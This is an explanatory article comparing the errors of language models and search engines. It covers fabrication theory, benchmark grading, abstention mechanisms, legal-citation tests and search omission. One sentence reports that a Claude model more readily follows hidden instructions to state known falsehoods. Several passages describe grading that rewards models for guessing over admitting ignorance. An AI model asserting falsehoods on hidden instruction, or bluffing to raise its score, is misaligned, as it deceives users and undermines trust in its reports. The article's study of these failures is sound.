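# Language models as a source of information, and how their errors differ from those of search engines

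## How a search engine, a language model and a primary source answer a question

A search engine is a program that finds documents matching a query, and a language model is a program that writes text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public has been able to ask language models questions and get replies in ordinary sentences. Both tools are intermediaries between a person with a question and the document in which someone first recorded the answer, but they make different kinds of errors because they do different work.

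The share of people who use AI to look things up has more than tripled in two years. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reported that 38% of survey respondents had used it to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. The figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), which Simon co-wrote and which covers nine countries, six of them surveyed since 2024. People also encounter AI without seeking it out, and 57% had come across AI-written answers or summaries that week, largely through search engines. Users seem to value speed more than reliability. Asked about reasons for using AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers and only 21% chose more reliable information, although three quarters of those who put factual questions to AI trusted the answers. Fewer people use AI for news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots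 for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report, put weekly use at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier.

The question "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" is useful for comparing the tools. Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer and human rights campaigner who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while serving a prison sentence. These facts are well documented outside China, but the Chinese government has worked to keep them from its citizens, so a wrong or missing answer about him can have more than one cause.

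### A search engine

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a question. In its guide for website owners, Google divides the whole process into crawling, indexing and serving.

Crawling means finding and downloading web pages. No central register of web pages exists, so Google's crawler, Googlebot, follows links from pages it has already visited and reads the lists of pages that site owners submit. It also runs each page's scripts, as a browser would, because many sites use scripts to load their text. It misses some pages because their owners block crawlers or require a login.

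In the indexing stage, software analyses the text of each page, groups pages with much the same content, picks one to represent each group and stores the results in a very large database. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of such a database as an inverted index, which, like the index of a book, lists the pages where each term occurs. It also records how often the term occurs and in what position. When someone types "Liu Xiaobo", the engine looks up the name in this index and immediately finds candidate pages.

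The search engine then chooses and orders those candidates, a step called serving. Google uses hundreds of factors, including the user's language, location and device. It also considers links from other pages, on the principle that a page many others link to is probably worth reading.

A search engine gives the user a list of documents written by other people. A search for Liu Xiaobo might return the Nobel Committee's announcement, an encyclopedia article and an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement. That report, *Chinese dissident Liu wins Nobel Peace Prize* (Ritter and McDonald, 2010), covered both the award and China's complaint that the Committee had honoured "a criminal". Each document has a publisher, and the documents may disagree. The user has to read and weigh them, because the search engine supplies no statement of its own about Liu. Google does not guarantee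 that it will crawl, index or show any given page, and the user cannot tell from the list that a page is missing.

### A language model answering from memory

An answer from memory is one that a language model produces from its training alone, with no search. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. In practice the program takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next word is. (Most models use fragments of words, called tokens, but the principle is the same.) The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

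$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \dots \times P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the words that come next in the text. Every article about Liu Xiaobo shifts the weights slightly, as does every other article. The finished model can reproduce some passages word for word, but it has no separate record about Liu Xiaobo to look up.

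A model with only this training continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. People, or other models standing in for them, compare candidate replies, and the training makes replies like the preferred ones more probable. This stage affects the model's manner, how often it abstains (replies that it doesn't know or isn't sure) and how often it refuses (declines for a reason other than lack of knowledge). Finally, the provider places instructions, which the user normally doesn't see, at the start of every conversation.

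To answer the question about Liu Xiaobo, the model calculates a probability for each possible first word of a reply, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next word. After "Liu Xiaobo was a", the word "Chinese" should be very probable, and after that "writer" or "dissident". The selection usually involves some chance, which developers control through a setting called temperature. Where the training text was plentiful and accurate, the probable continuation tends to be true. Where the text was sparse, or later training has shifted the probabilities away from the true continuation, the same procedure produces an equally fluent sentence that may be false.

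A language model's answer has no identifiable author. Web writers, raters and the people who drafted the model's hidden instructions all influenced it, but none of them wrote or signed it. A reader who doubts it has to check another source.

### A search-connected assistant

A search-connected assistant retrieves web pages and then writes an answer from them, a technique engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, are one example.

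As Zhang and colleagues describe the process, the assistant interprets the question and, if it is complex, splits it into narrower queries. For Liu Xiaobo, these might cover his life, his prize and his death. The assistant retrieves pages for each query, ranks them and selects the most relevant text. It adds this text to the question in the model's input, and the model writes its reply word by word, as it does when answering from memory. The passages about Liu Xiaobo make words that agree with them more probable, but not certain. The model can still garble a passage or rely on its weights instead, and an error in a retrieved page can pass straight into the summary.

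An assistant with a search function gives the user a statement, sometimes without links. Zhang and colleagues ran 55,936 queries, most of them built from trending searches of July and August 2025, on six assistants and on Google and Bing. The assistants linked to an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 for the search engines. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. The researchers suggest that these assistants may rely more on what the model learned in training, or may have a stricter rule about when to display a source. Both products have had newer models since, so the shares may have changed. Users still can't assume that an assistant with a search function has shown where its answer came from.

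Links help only the people who follow them. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Much of that gap exists because only 9% used chatbots for news at all. Somewhat under half of those users appear to click through regularly, though respondents may overstate how often they do.

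### A primary source

A primary source is the document, record, dataset or first-hand account from which a claim originates. The primary source for the claim that Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize, and for the reasons he won it, is the announcement that the Norwegian Nobel Committee (2010) issued in Oslo on 8 October 2010. The Committee gave him the prize "for his long and non-violent struggle for fundamental human rights in China". It said that he took part in the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and was a leading author of Charter 08, a manifesto for human rights in China published in December 2008. It added that he was sentenced the following year to eleven years in prison and two years' loss of political rights for "inciting subversion of state power".

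With a primary source, the user has the document itself, with a date and an author who is accountable for it. Nobel Prize Outreach (2010) also names its presenter, Thorbjørn Jagland, then chairman of the Nobel Committee.

The Nobel Committee's 2010 announcement is a primary source for the Committee's decision and reasoning. For Liu Xiaobo's sentence the primary source is the court's judgment, and for the demands of Charter 08 it is the charter. The Committee also took a side by accusing China of breaching international agreements and its own constitution, so a reader who wants the Chinese government's case must look elsewhere. The announcement predates Liu's death in detention in 2017, which the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders mentions in its report *Controlling information in the age of AI*. A reader also has to find the announcement first, most likely with a search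 engine or an assistant.

### What "reliable" can mean

Calling a source reliable can mean that its answers are usually right, that it usually has an answer, that it gives the same answer when asked again, or that readers can check its answers. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time it is asked. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) measures this consistency separately from correctness. One of its tests puts the same 100 questions from each of several exams to a model four times and counts those on which the model chose the same option every time, so a wrong answer repeated four times counts as stable. Search results also vary with the user's location and language, whereas a published document has the same words for every reader. An answer that a model gives from memory may be correct and still give the reader no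 way to confirm it. If an assistant gives a grounded answer, meaning one fully supported by the sources it links to, the reader can confirm it from those links.

One can count both how many questions a tool answers and how many it gets right. Suppose a tool receives 100 questions, gives a definite answer to 50 and gets 40 right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | definite answers ÷ all questions | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
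| Conditional accuracy | correct answers ÷ definite answers | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| End-to-end accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |

End-to-end accuracy is the product of the other two, so it counts a missing answer the same as a wrong one, although for many users a wrong answer is worse. If the same tool guessed at the remaining 50 questions and got 10 right, its end-to-end accuracy would rise from 40% to 50%, even though its false answers would increase from 10 to 50. Only conditional accuracy, which would fall from 80% to 50%, would show that the tool's answers had become less reliable.

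Real results can diverge in the same way. In two of the test conditions in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, end-to-end accuracy on 1,140 exam questions was about 59%. Conditional accuracy was also 59% in the condition that produced a usable choice on all but one question, but it was 73% in the condition that produced a usable choice on only 921.

Applying these measures to a search engine takes an extra step, because a list of links is neither right nor wrong. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) solved this by simulating a person who reads the list. They took yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs and labelled each of the top ten results as a yes, a no or uncertain. Their "lazy" user accepts the first definite answer on the page, while their "diligent" user takes the majority of the first three. If the page has too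 few definite answers, the search counts as giving none.

The result also depends on which questions are counted. Liu and colleagues used 12,165 questions, but the Chinese search engine Sogou returned no usable AI summary for 3,711 of them. The researchers left those questions out of Sogou's end-to-end figure, so it doesn't reflect how often a user would have got no usable summary.

A question like "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" has no yes-or-no answer, so researchers need a rule for what counts as correct. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) judged a reply completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the right answer. A reply about Gao Yu, for instance, had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. One model in their study called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, which would be incorrect under any rule of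 this kind.

### The claim to be tested

That reply is a fabrication, a false statement generated as if it were known. The more common word is hallucination, and neither word implies intent. The corresponding failure in a search engine is omission, in which relevant, true information is missing from what the user sees. Both failures can be accidental, but they can also result from suppression, in which someone deliberately keeps true information from users by removing it, making the tool refuse or evade, or putting something false in its place.

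Pan and Xu argue that censorship is less obvious in a language model than in older forms, which remove a page or block access to it. A censored model usually still replies, with an apology, an excuse or a wrong answer. They make this argument when discussing their results but did not test it. Their experiment recorded nine models' replies to 145 questions about Chinese politics, not what readers made of them. The argument is also open to doubt, because a page missing from search results is hard to notice too, while a model's flat refusal is easy to spot.

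The claim is that language models fail mainly by fabricating information and search engines mainly by omitting it. On this view, suppression is harder to detect in a language model, because a deliberate falsehood looks like one of its ordinary mistakes.

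## Fabrication: why a model gives an answer it does not know

A deliberate falsehood can be mistaken for a fabrication only if fabrications are common. They are common in language models because pretraining produces them and the usual ways of grading a model reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Fabrication and other false answers

In a plain case of fabrication, a model lacks a fact and makes one up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates, none in the right season. They also asked three models for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and year, but all the titles and years were wrong.

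Lying differs from fabrication because a liar knows the true answer and gives another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has documented something close to lying. It reported that when Claude Mythos 5.1 judges the harm to be low, it is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow hidden instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

A model can also give a wrong answer because it has accurately learned a false claim from its training text. For example, many people have written that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and a model may repeat this. Kalai and colleagues call such errors "garbage in, garbage out", and note that training after pretraining removes some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

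Other answers are out of date rather than fabricated. Article 32 was part of Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law until a royal decree repealed it, so a model that says what the article covers may be repeating the old text or making up a subject. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked models about this article, and two of the four replies attributed some content to it. Alrajeh counted any such reply as a fabrication, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

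Bad reasoning produces false answers even when the model has all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered two or three. A model receives text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't work with single letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

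A reader who sees only the false sentence often can't tell which of these happened. Asking again helps a little, since guesses tend to vary, as the three birthdays did. Researchers also classify these errors differently. Kalai and colleagues call any plausible falsehood a hallucination, including a miscount, so their theory covers more than fabrication in the narrow sense.

### Why true training text still yields false statements

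Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model, meaning a model after pretraining and before any further training, would make false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites its training text. But these models do not do the job of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of language in general, including sentences that are not in the training text. The argument therefore has to show that a model that does this job well will also generate falsehoods.

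It begins by comparing generating a valid statement with classifying an existing statement as valid or not. Generating is at least as hard, because a program that reliably generates valid statements has in effect ruled out the invalid ones. Anything that makes classifying difficult should therefore also cause errors in generating.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the examples are true statements drawn from the training text and half are false statements picked at random from all the plausible false ones. They then turn the language model into a classifier. If the model gives a statement a probability greater than one divided by the number of plausible false statements, the classifier labels it valid. Otherwise the classifier labels it false. They prove that

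$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of false statements}} \;-\; \delta$$

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

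The proof considers the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make. If it accepts a false statement, the model gave that statement a probability above the threshold and will generate it correspondingly often. If it rejects some true statements, those make up a certain share of real text, and a calibrated model assigns the same share of its probability to all the statements below the threshold. Each of these statements has only a tiny probability, and too few of them are true to account for the total, so most of it goes to false statements. The factor of 2 appears because true and false examples each make up half of the test, which halves the weight of each kind of mistake.

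For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The calibration term should also be small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities up or down would improve its fit to the training text, and pretraining adjusts the model to improve that fit. OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 fit this expectation. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and the match became worse after further training.

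A base model will make errors wherever true and false statements are hard to tell apart. Large models hardly ever misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, but they can get a birthday wrong because no pattern predicts it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs would teach it to work out a pet's birthday.

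### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, from the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

The model may have memorised every birthday it saw only once, but the number of facts seen once gives an estimate of how many facts it has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of 100 birthday notices concern people who appear only once, new names are still turning up at about that rate, so the chance that the next notice concerns somebody new is about 20%. A base model asked about that person has no information about their birthday, but if it has learned to answer such questions with dates, it will generate a date.

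The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the 20%:

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s \;-\; \frac{2}{m} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and *N* is the number of training examples. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays, *m* is 364, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. With a billion examples, the third term subtracts another half point, and a perfectly calibrated model would err at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, the third term grows to 12 points and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. The corrections are small at the scale of pretraining, but they mean that "at least 20%" is a rounded figure.

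Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about *s*, so the bound could not be made much stronger. The bound still allows many reliable answers. Large models seldom err about Einstein's birthday, because so many texts mention it. Likewise, an unintended error about who Liu Xiaobo was should be rare in a model trained on much English text. It would be less surprising in a model trained mostly on Chinese text from which censors had removed him.

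### Why further training leaves the guesses in

Developers give a base model further training, partly to stop it from confidently stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues attribute the limited success of this training to how the field scores models. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know".

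A benchmark that measures only accuracy never rewards a model for abstaining. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, guessing 10 September gives it a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while abstaining gives it none. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. The researchers compare the models to students, who also bluff in exams but learn elsewhere in life that bluffing has bad consequences.

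They propose to charge for wrong answers and to announce the charge in the question. The instructions state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for giving that answer is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that maximises its score will therefore answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain when it doesn't.

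Take a threshold of 75% and a model that is 60% sure. The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If the model answers, it can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to abstain and score 0. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) The same model should answer under more lenient rules:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Better choice |
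|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

Some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and earlier researchers had tried penalties on language models. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. First, they want tests to state the confidence threshold, because one model can then be the best at every threshold, whereas with an unstated penalty each developer has to guess how cautious the model should be. Second, they want penalties in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate test of fabrication would do little good while hundreds of other tests went on rewarding guesses.

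This half of the argument is weaker than the first. The mathematics shows that guessing raises a score, but not that developers train models hard enough on such scores to cause the guessing seen in practice. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which changing the grading reduced fabrication, and OpenAI concedes in its own summary that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

### The assumptions, and the reply that a model can abstain

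The theory assumes that training text has no errors and that each question about an arbitrary fact has one correct answer, worded in only one way. It counts each answer as right, wrong or an abstention and ignores how serious an error is, so a long biography with one false detail counts as wrong. Most of these simplifications do not weaken the conclusion. Real training text contains errors and real facts can be worded in many ways, so Kalai and colleagues expect real base models to make errors more often than the theory's minimum rate.

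The most important assumption behind the bound is calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match those of real text. Further training can end that match, and the bound then no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Anyone could avoid them by building a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI likewise argues that fabrication is avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

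The reply is correct, but the database program would be useless for most questions because it would almost never answer, even though every answer it gave would be right. The hard part of building a model that people would want to use is getting it to abstain on the right questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this trade-off is hard to avoid. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either generate some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

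Access to a search engine reduces fabrication without removing the incentive. When the search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still favours a guess.

### A default abstention that a familiar name switches off

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some internal signal that separates known from unknown. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the calculations inside models, described such a signal in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, by building a more readable approximation of it from "features" and tracing how some features strengthen or weaken others. Each feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to go with a recognisable idea.

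One group of features, associated with being unable to answer, is active by default when the model receives a question in its role as an assistant, and pushes it towards an apology. Other features become active for familiar people and things, and suppress this group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball because the familiar name had switched off the default. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it declined to answer.

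The researchers then artificially activated the features for a known answer while asking about Batkin, and the model replied that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

The mechanism goes wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The team asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he hadn't written. His name probably suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, although the model had no reliable record of his papers. Without that default, the model generates whatever title is most probable.

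This account complements the statistical one. Pretraining leaves a model without many rare facts, and later training teaches it to abstain, but whether it abstains depends partly on whether it recognises the subject of the question, not just on whether it knows the answer. Fabrications should therefore cluster around fairly well-known subjects, where readers have less reason to be suspicious than with unknown ones. The evidence for this is still thin. It comes from a handful of prompts to one small model, and the team said its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Larger, more recent models may work differently.

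### Benchmarks that count abstentions

Several benchmarks now report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Their questions differ, so a score on one is a poor guide to a score on another, but each can show how two models handle the same gaps in knowledge.

OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model slightly ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers. With 1 point for each correct answer and a penalty of 3 points for each error, the newer model would score −56 per 100 questions and the older one −201. Abstaining on every question would score 0, though nobody had told the models about a penalty.

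*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of the test, but doesn't give the share it got wrong. On 100Q-Hard, another set of hard questions, the same model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong.

Google's FACTS suite includes a test of answers from memory called FACTS Parametric. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, collected 2,104 questions that reflect what users ask and whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed, so the error rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. Of the 15 models they tested in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 76.4%. It abstained on 1.4% of the questions and answered about 22% wrongly. GPT-5 mini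 got only 16% right, but it abstained on two thirds of the questions, so it gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, about 16%.

The newest figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so 0 means as many wrong as right. When the test launched in November 2025, the leading models scored barely above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By the start of November 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the company had revised the questions, removing those that had become too easy. The closest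 figure for OpenAI is from September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the older questions (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*).

The same source also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a rate of 72.6%. Since the model had answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions.

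The published scores can be used to compare the leading models in the same terms used for the other tests. The figures for wrong answers on FACTS and AA-Omniscience, and for Gemini 4 Carbon's right answers, were calculated from the other figures. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
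| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | FACTS Parametric | 76% | 22% | 1% | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | FACTS Parametric | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, yet a definite answer from Gemini 4 Carbon is much more likely to be true. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of only 4%, but its overall score is no higher than 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate of all on the older questions, at 1%. That fits OpenAI's remark that a small model may recognise its limits more easily, because a model that knows nothing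 about a subject has less to assess than one that knows a little.

Newer models don't always fabricate less. Fable 5.1 gave about two percentage points more right answers than Fable 5 and about two points more wrong ones, so its net score didn't change. Anthropic found the same pattern in Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. The developer partly decides when a model answers, and a developer that wants a high accuracy score has a reason to favour guessing.

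Scoreboards have begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues asked for. The main index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight: 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding false answers. Accuracy still counts twice as much, but a model that guessed at every question would lose the whole 5%, whereas ordinary grading would not penalize guessing.

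### Legal citations with "unsure" as an allowed answer

If models fabricated only because they were forced to answer, letting them decline should largely stop it. In July 2026, Alrajeh tested legal citations by asking which article of a law governs a given matter. The instructions always allowed the model to reply that no such article exists or that it was unsure.

The 120 questions, each in Arabic and English, covered the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which people have discussed extensively online, and the Saudi data protection law, which is newer and much less discussed. Alrajeh used three free-to-use models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Limits on free use cut the planned 720 responses to 372, only 55 of them from Gemini.

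When asked directly for an article of the GDPR, the models were right in 94% to 100% of replies and fabricated in at most 6%. For the Saudi law, they were right in only 7% to 40% of replies and fabricated in 60% to 77%. The language of the question made little difference, because the models lacked knowledge of the Saudi law itself.

Alrajeh also asked questions for which no article was the right answer. The models recognised this for 89% of the questions about the GDPR and 50% of those about the Saudi law. They did worst on deadlines that appear only in the Saudi implementing regulations, such as the 72 hours for reporting a data breach. In six of nine replies, they attributed the deadline to an article of the law itself. In another set of questions, Alrajeh suggested a wrong article number and asked whether it was correct. The models agreed in 19% of replies.

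The models' stated confidence barely distinguished fabricated citations from right answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.8 or more for 91% of the fabrications. It averaged 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for right answers, so a cut-off strict enough to catch most of the fabrications would also have rejected most of the right answers.

These results are consistent with both explanations of fabrication. Article numbers are arbitrary facts, and those of the Saudi law presumably appear rarely in training text. Data protection is also a familiar subject, which may be enough to switch off a model's default of abstaining. But Alrajeh didn't examine the models' training text or internal workings, so the study doesn't test either explanation. The instructions also allowed the models to abstain but set no penalty for a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave if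 there were one. The models were modest by 2026 standards, and Alrajeh had switched off Gemini's step-by-step reasoning.

The wrong citations were hard to spot. Where the Saudi law had a relevant article, 40% of the wrong numbers were within three of the right one, and the most common error was to be off by exactly one. The models wrongly cited a few articles repeatedly, including Article 13, on the duty to inform people, which they wrongly cited 12 times. In the 15 replies where using the GDPR's article number for the Saudi law would have been the obvious mistake, they never made it. Nearly every false citation therefore pointed to an article that exists, and a reader would have had to open the law to find out that the article concerned something else.

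## Omission: how search engines fail, and when models omit too

A false citation at least gives the reader an article number to look up. When a search engine fails, it usually omits a relevant page, leaving the reader nothing to check. Search specialists measure these failures with two ratios, recall and precision.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of all relevant pages that the search engine shows. Precision is the share of the pages it shows that are relevant. Suppose 20 relevant pages exist, and a search returns 10 results that include 6 of them:

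$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{10} = 60\% \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6}{20} = 30\%$$

The user never sees the other 14 relevant pages. With room for only ten results, even a perfect engine would have left out ten.

Anyone can work out the precision of a search by reading the results. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on how many relevant pages exist, which nobody knows for the open web. Users therefore notice irrelevant results far more easily than missing ones.

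Low recall often does no harm. Someone who wants to know when Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize needs only one good page, and many pages give the date. Omission matters more when only one or two pages contain the fact, or when pages disagree and the engine shows only one side.

### Why a relevant page does not appear

Some pages never enter the index because their owners keep the crawler out or no other page links to them. No query will bring up such a page.

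Other pages are in the index but rank too low for most users to see. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, reported that fewer than 3% of Bing queries led the user to a second page of results, so few users would have seen a page ranked eleventh.

An index can also be out of date. It holds a copy of each page from the crawler's last visit, so the engine may match a query against text that has since changed. This matters most for facts that change by the hour. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives the example of school districts, which update their closure notices minute by minute in bad weather.

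Spam takes up places in search results that relevant pages could have had. Google regularly changes its ranking system to push spam down, but the effect on what people see can be small. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared results for the same 1.4 million queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Google completed three general updates and two spam updates in that time, but the average quality score of the websites in the results rose only from 0.782 to 0.792, on a scale where the least reliable sites score 0. The score measures a site's reliability, so it reflects spam only indirectly. The queries also weren't typical, since they came from social media posts that urged people to search for something.

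A badly worded query can hide pages that the engine would otherwise have shown. Golebiewski and boyd give the example of "subway", which can mean an underground railway or a chain of sandwich shops. Search engines learn from earlier searches, and in 2018 Bing's suggestions for completing the query included "menu", "coupons" and "nutrition". Someone who wanted the history of underground railways had to specify that in the query.

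The last cause lies outside the search engine. Some queries have little credible material to return, and Golebiewski and boyd call such queries data voids. They searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 inhabitants. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page consisted mostly of automatically generated pages from weather and property sites. Anyone could easily have reached the first page by publishing a few pages containing the name.

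People with an agenda exploit such gaps. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that his radicalisation began when he typed "black on white crime" into Google and found the website of a white supremacist group. Few websites outside the white supremacist movement used the phrase, so the movement's pages filled the results. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase and the results became more varied. White nationalists then promoted a new phrase.

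Recall is a poor measure of a data void. If no credible page exists, the engine has omitted nothing, and better ranking cannot help until somebody writes one. The engine can still warn the user, which is the closest it comes to abstaining. Google has done this with banners above the results. Robertson and colleagues saw one on about 1% of their queries, and nearly all of these banners warned that the results were a poor match for the query. At most 0.021% of queries produced a warning that the results might be unreliable. Those warnings stopped appearing in August 2024, although many of the same queries still led to low-quality sites. The researchers trained a model to find similar cases, and it flagged 29 to 58 times as many results pages as Google had.

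### What an omission leaves behind

A search that misses a page still returns a list of addresses, which the user can save and compare with another engine's list. The user can also look for a page whose address they already know.

Suppose a search for Liu Xiaobo doesn't show the Nobel Committee's announcement. The user can open the announcement's URL to confirm that it still exists, then search for an exact sentence from it or restrict the search to the Nobel Prize website. If the announcement now appears, the engine had indexed it but ranked it too low for the original query. If it still doesn't appear, it is probably missing from the index, either because crawling failed or because someone removed it. If a second engine shows it, the page is open to at least one crawler, so the first engine is more likely at fault.

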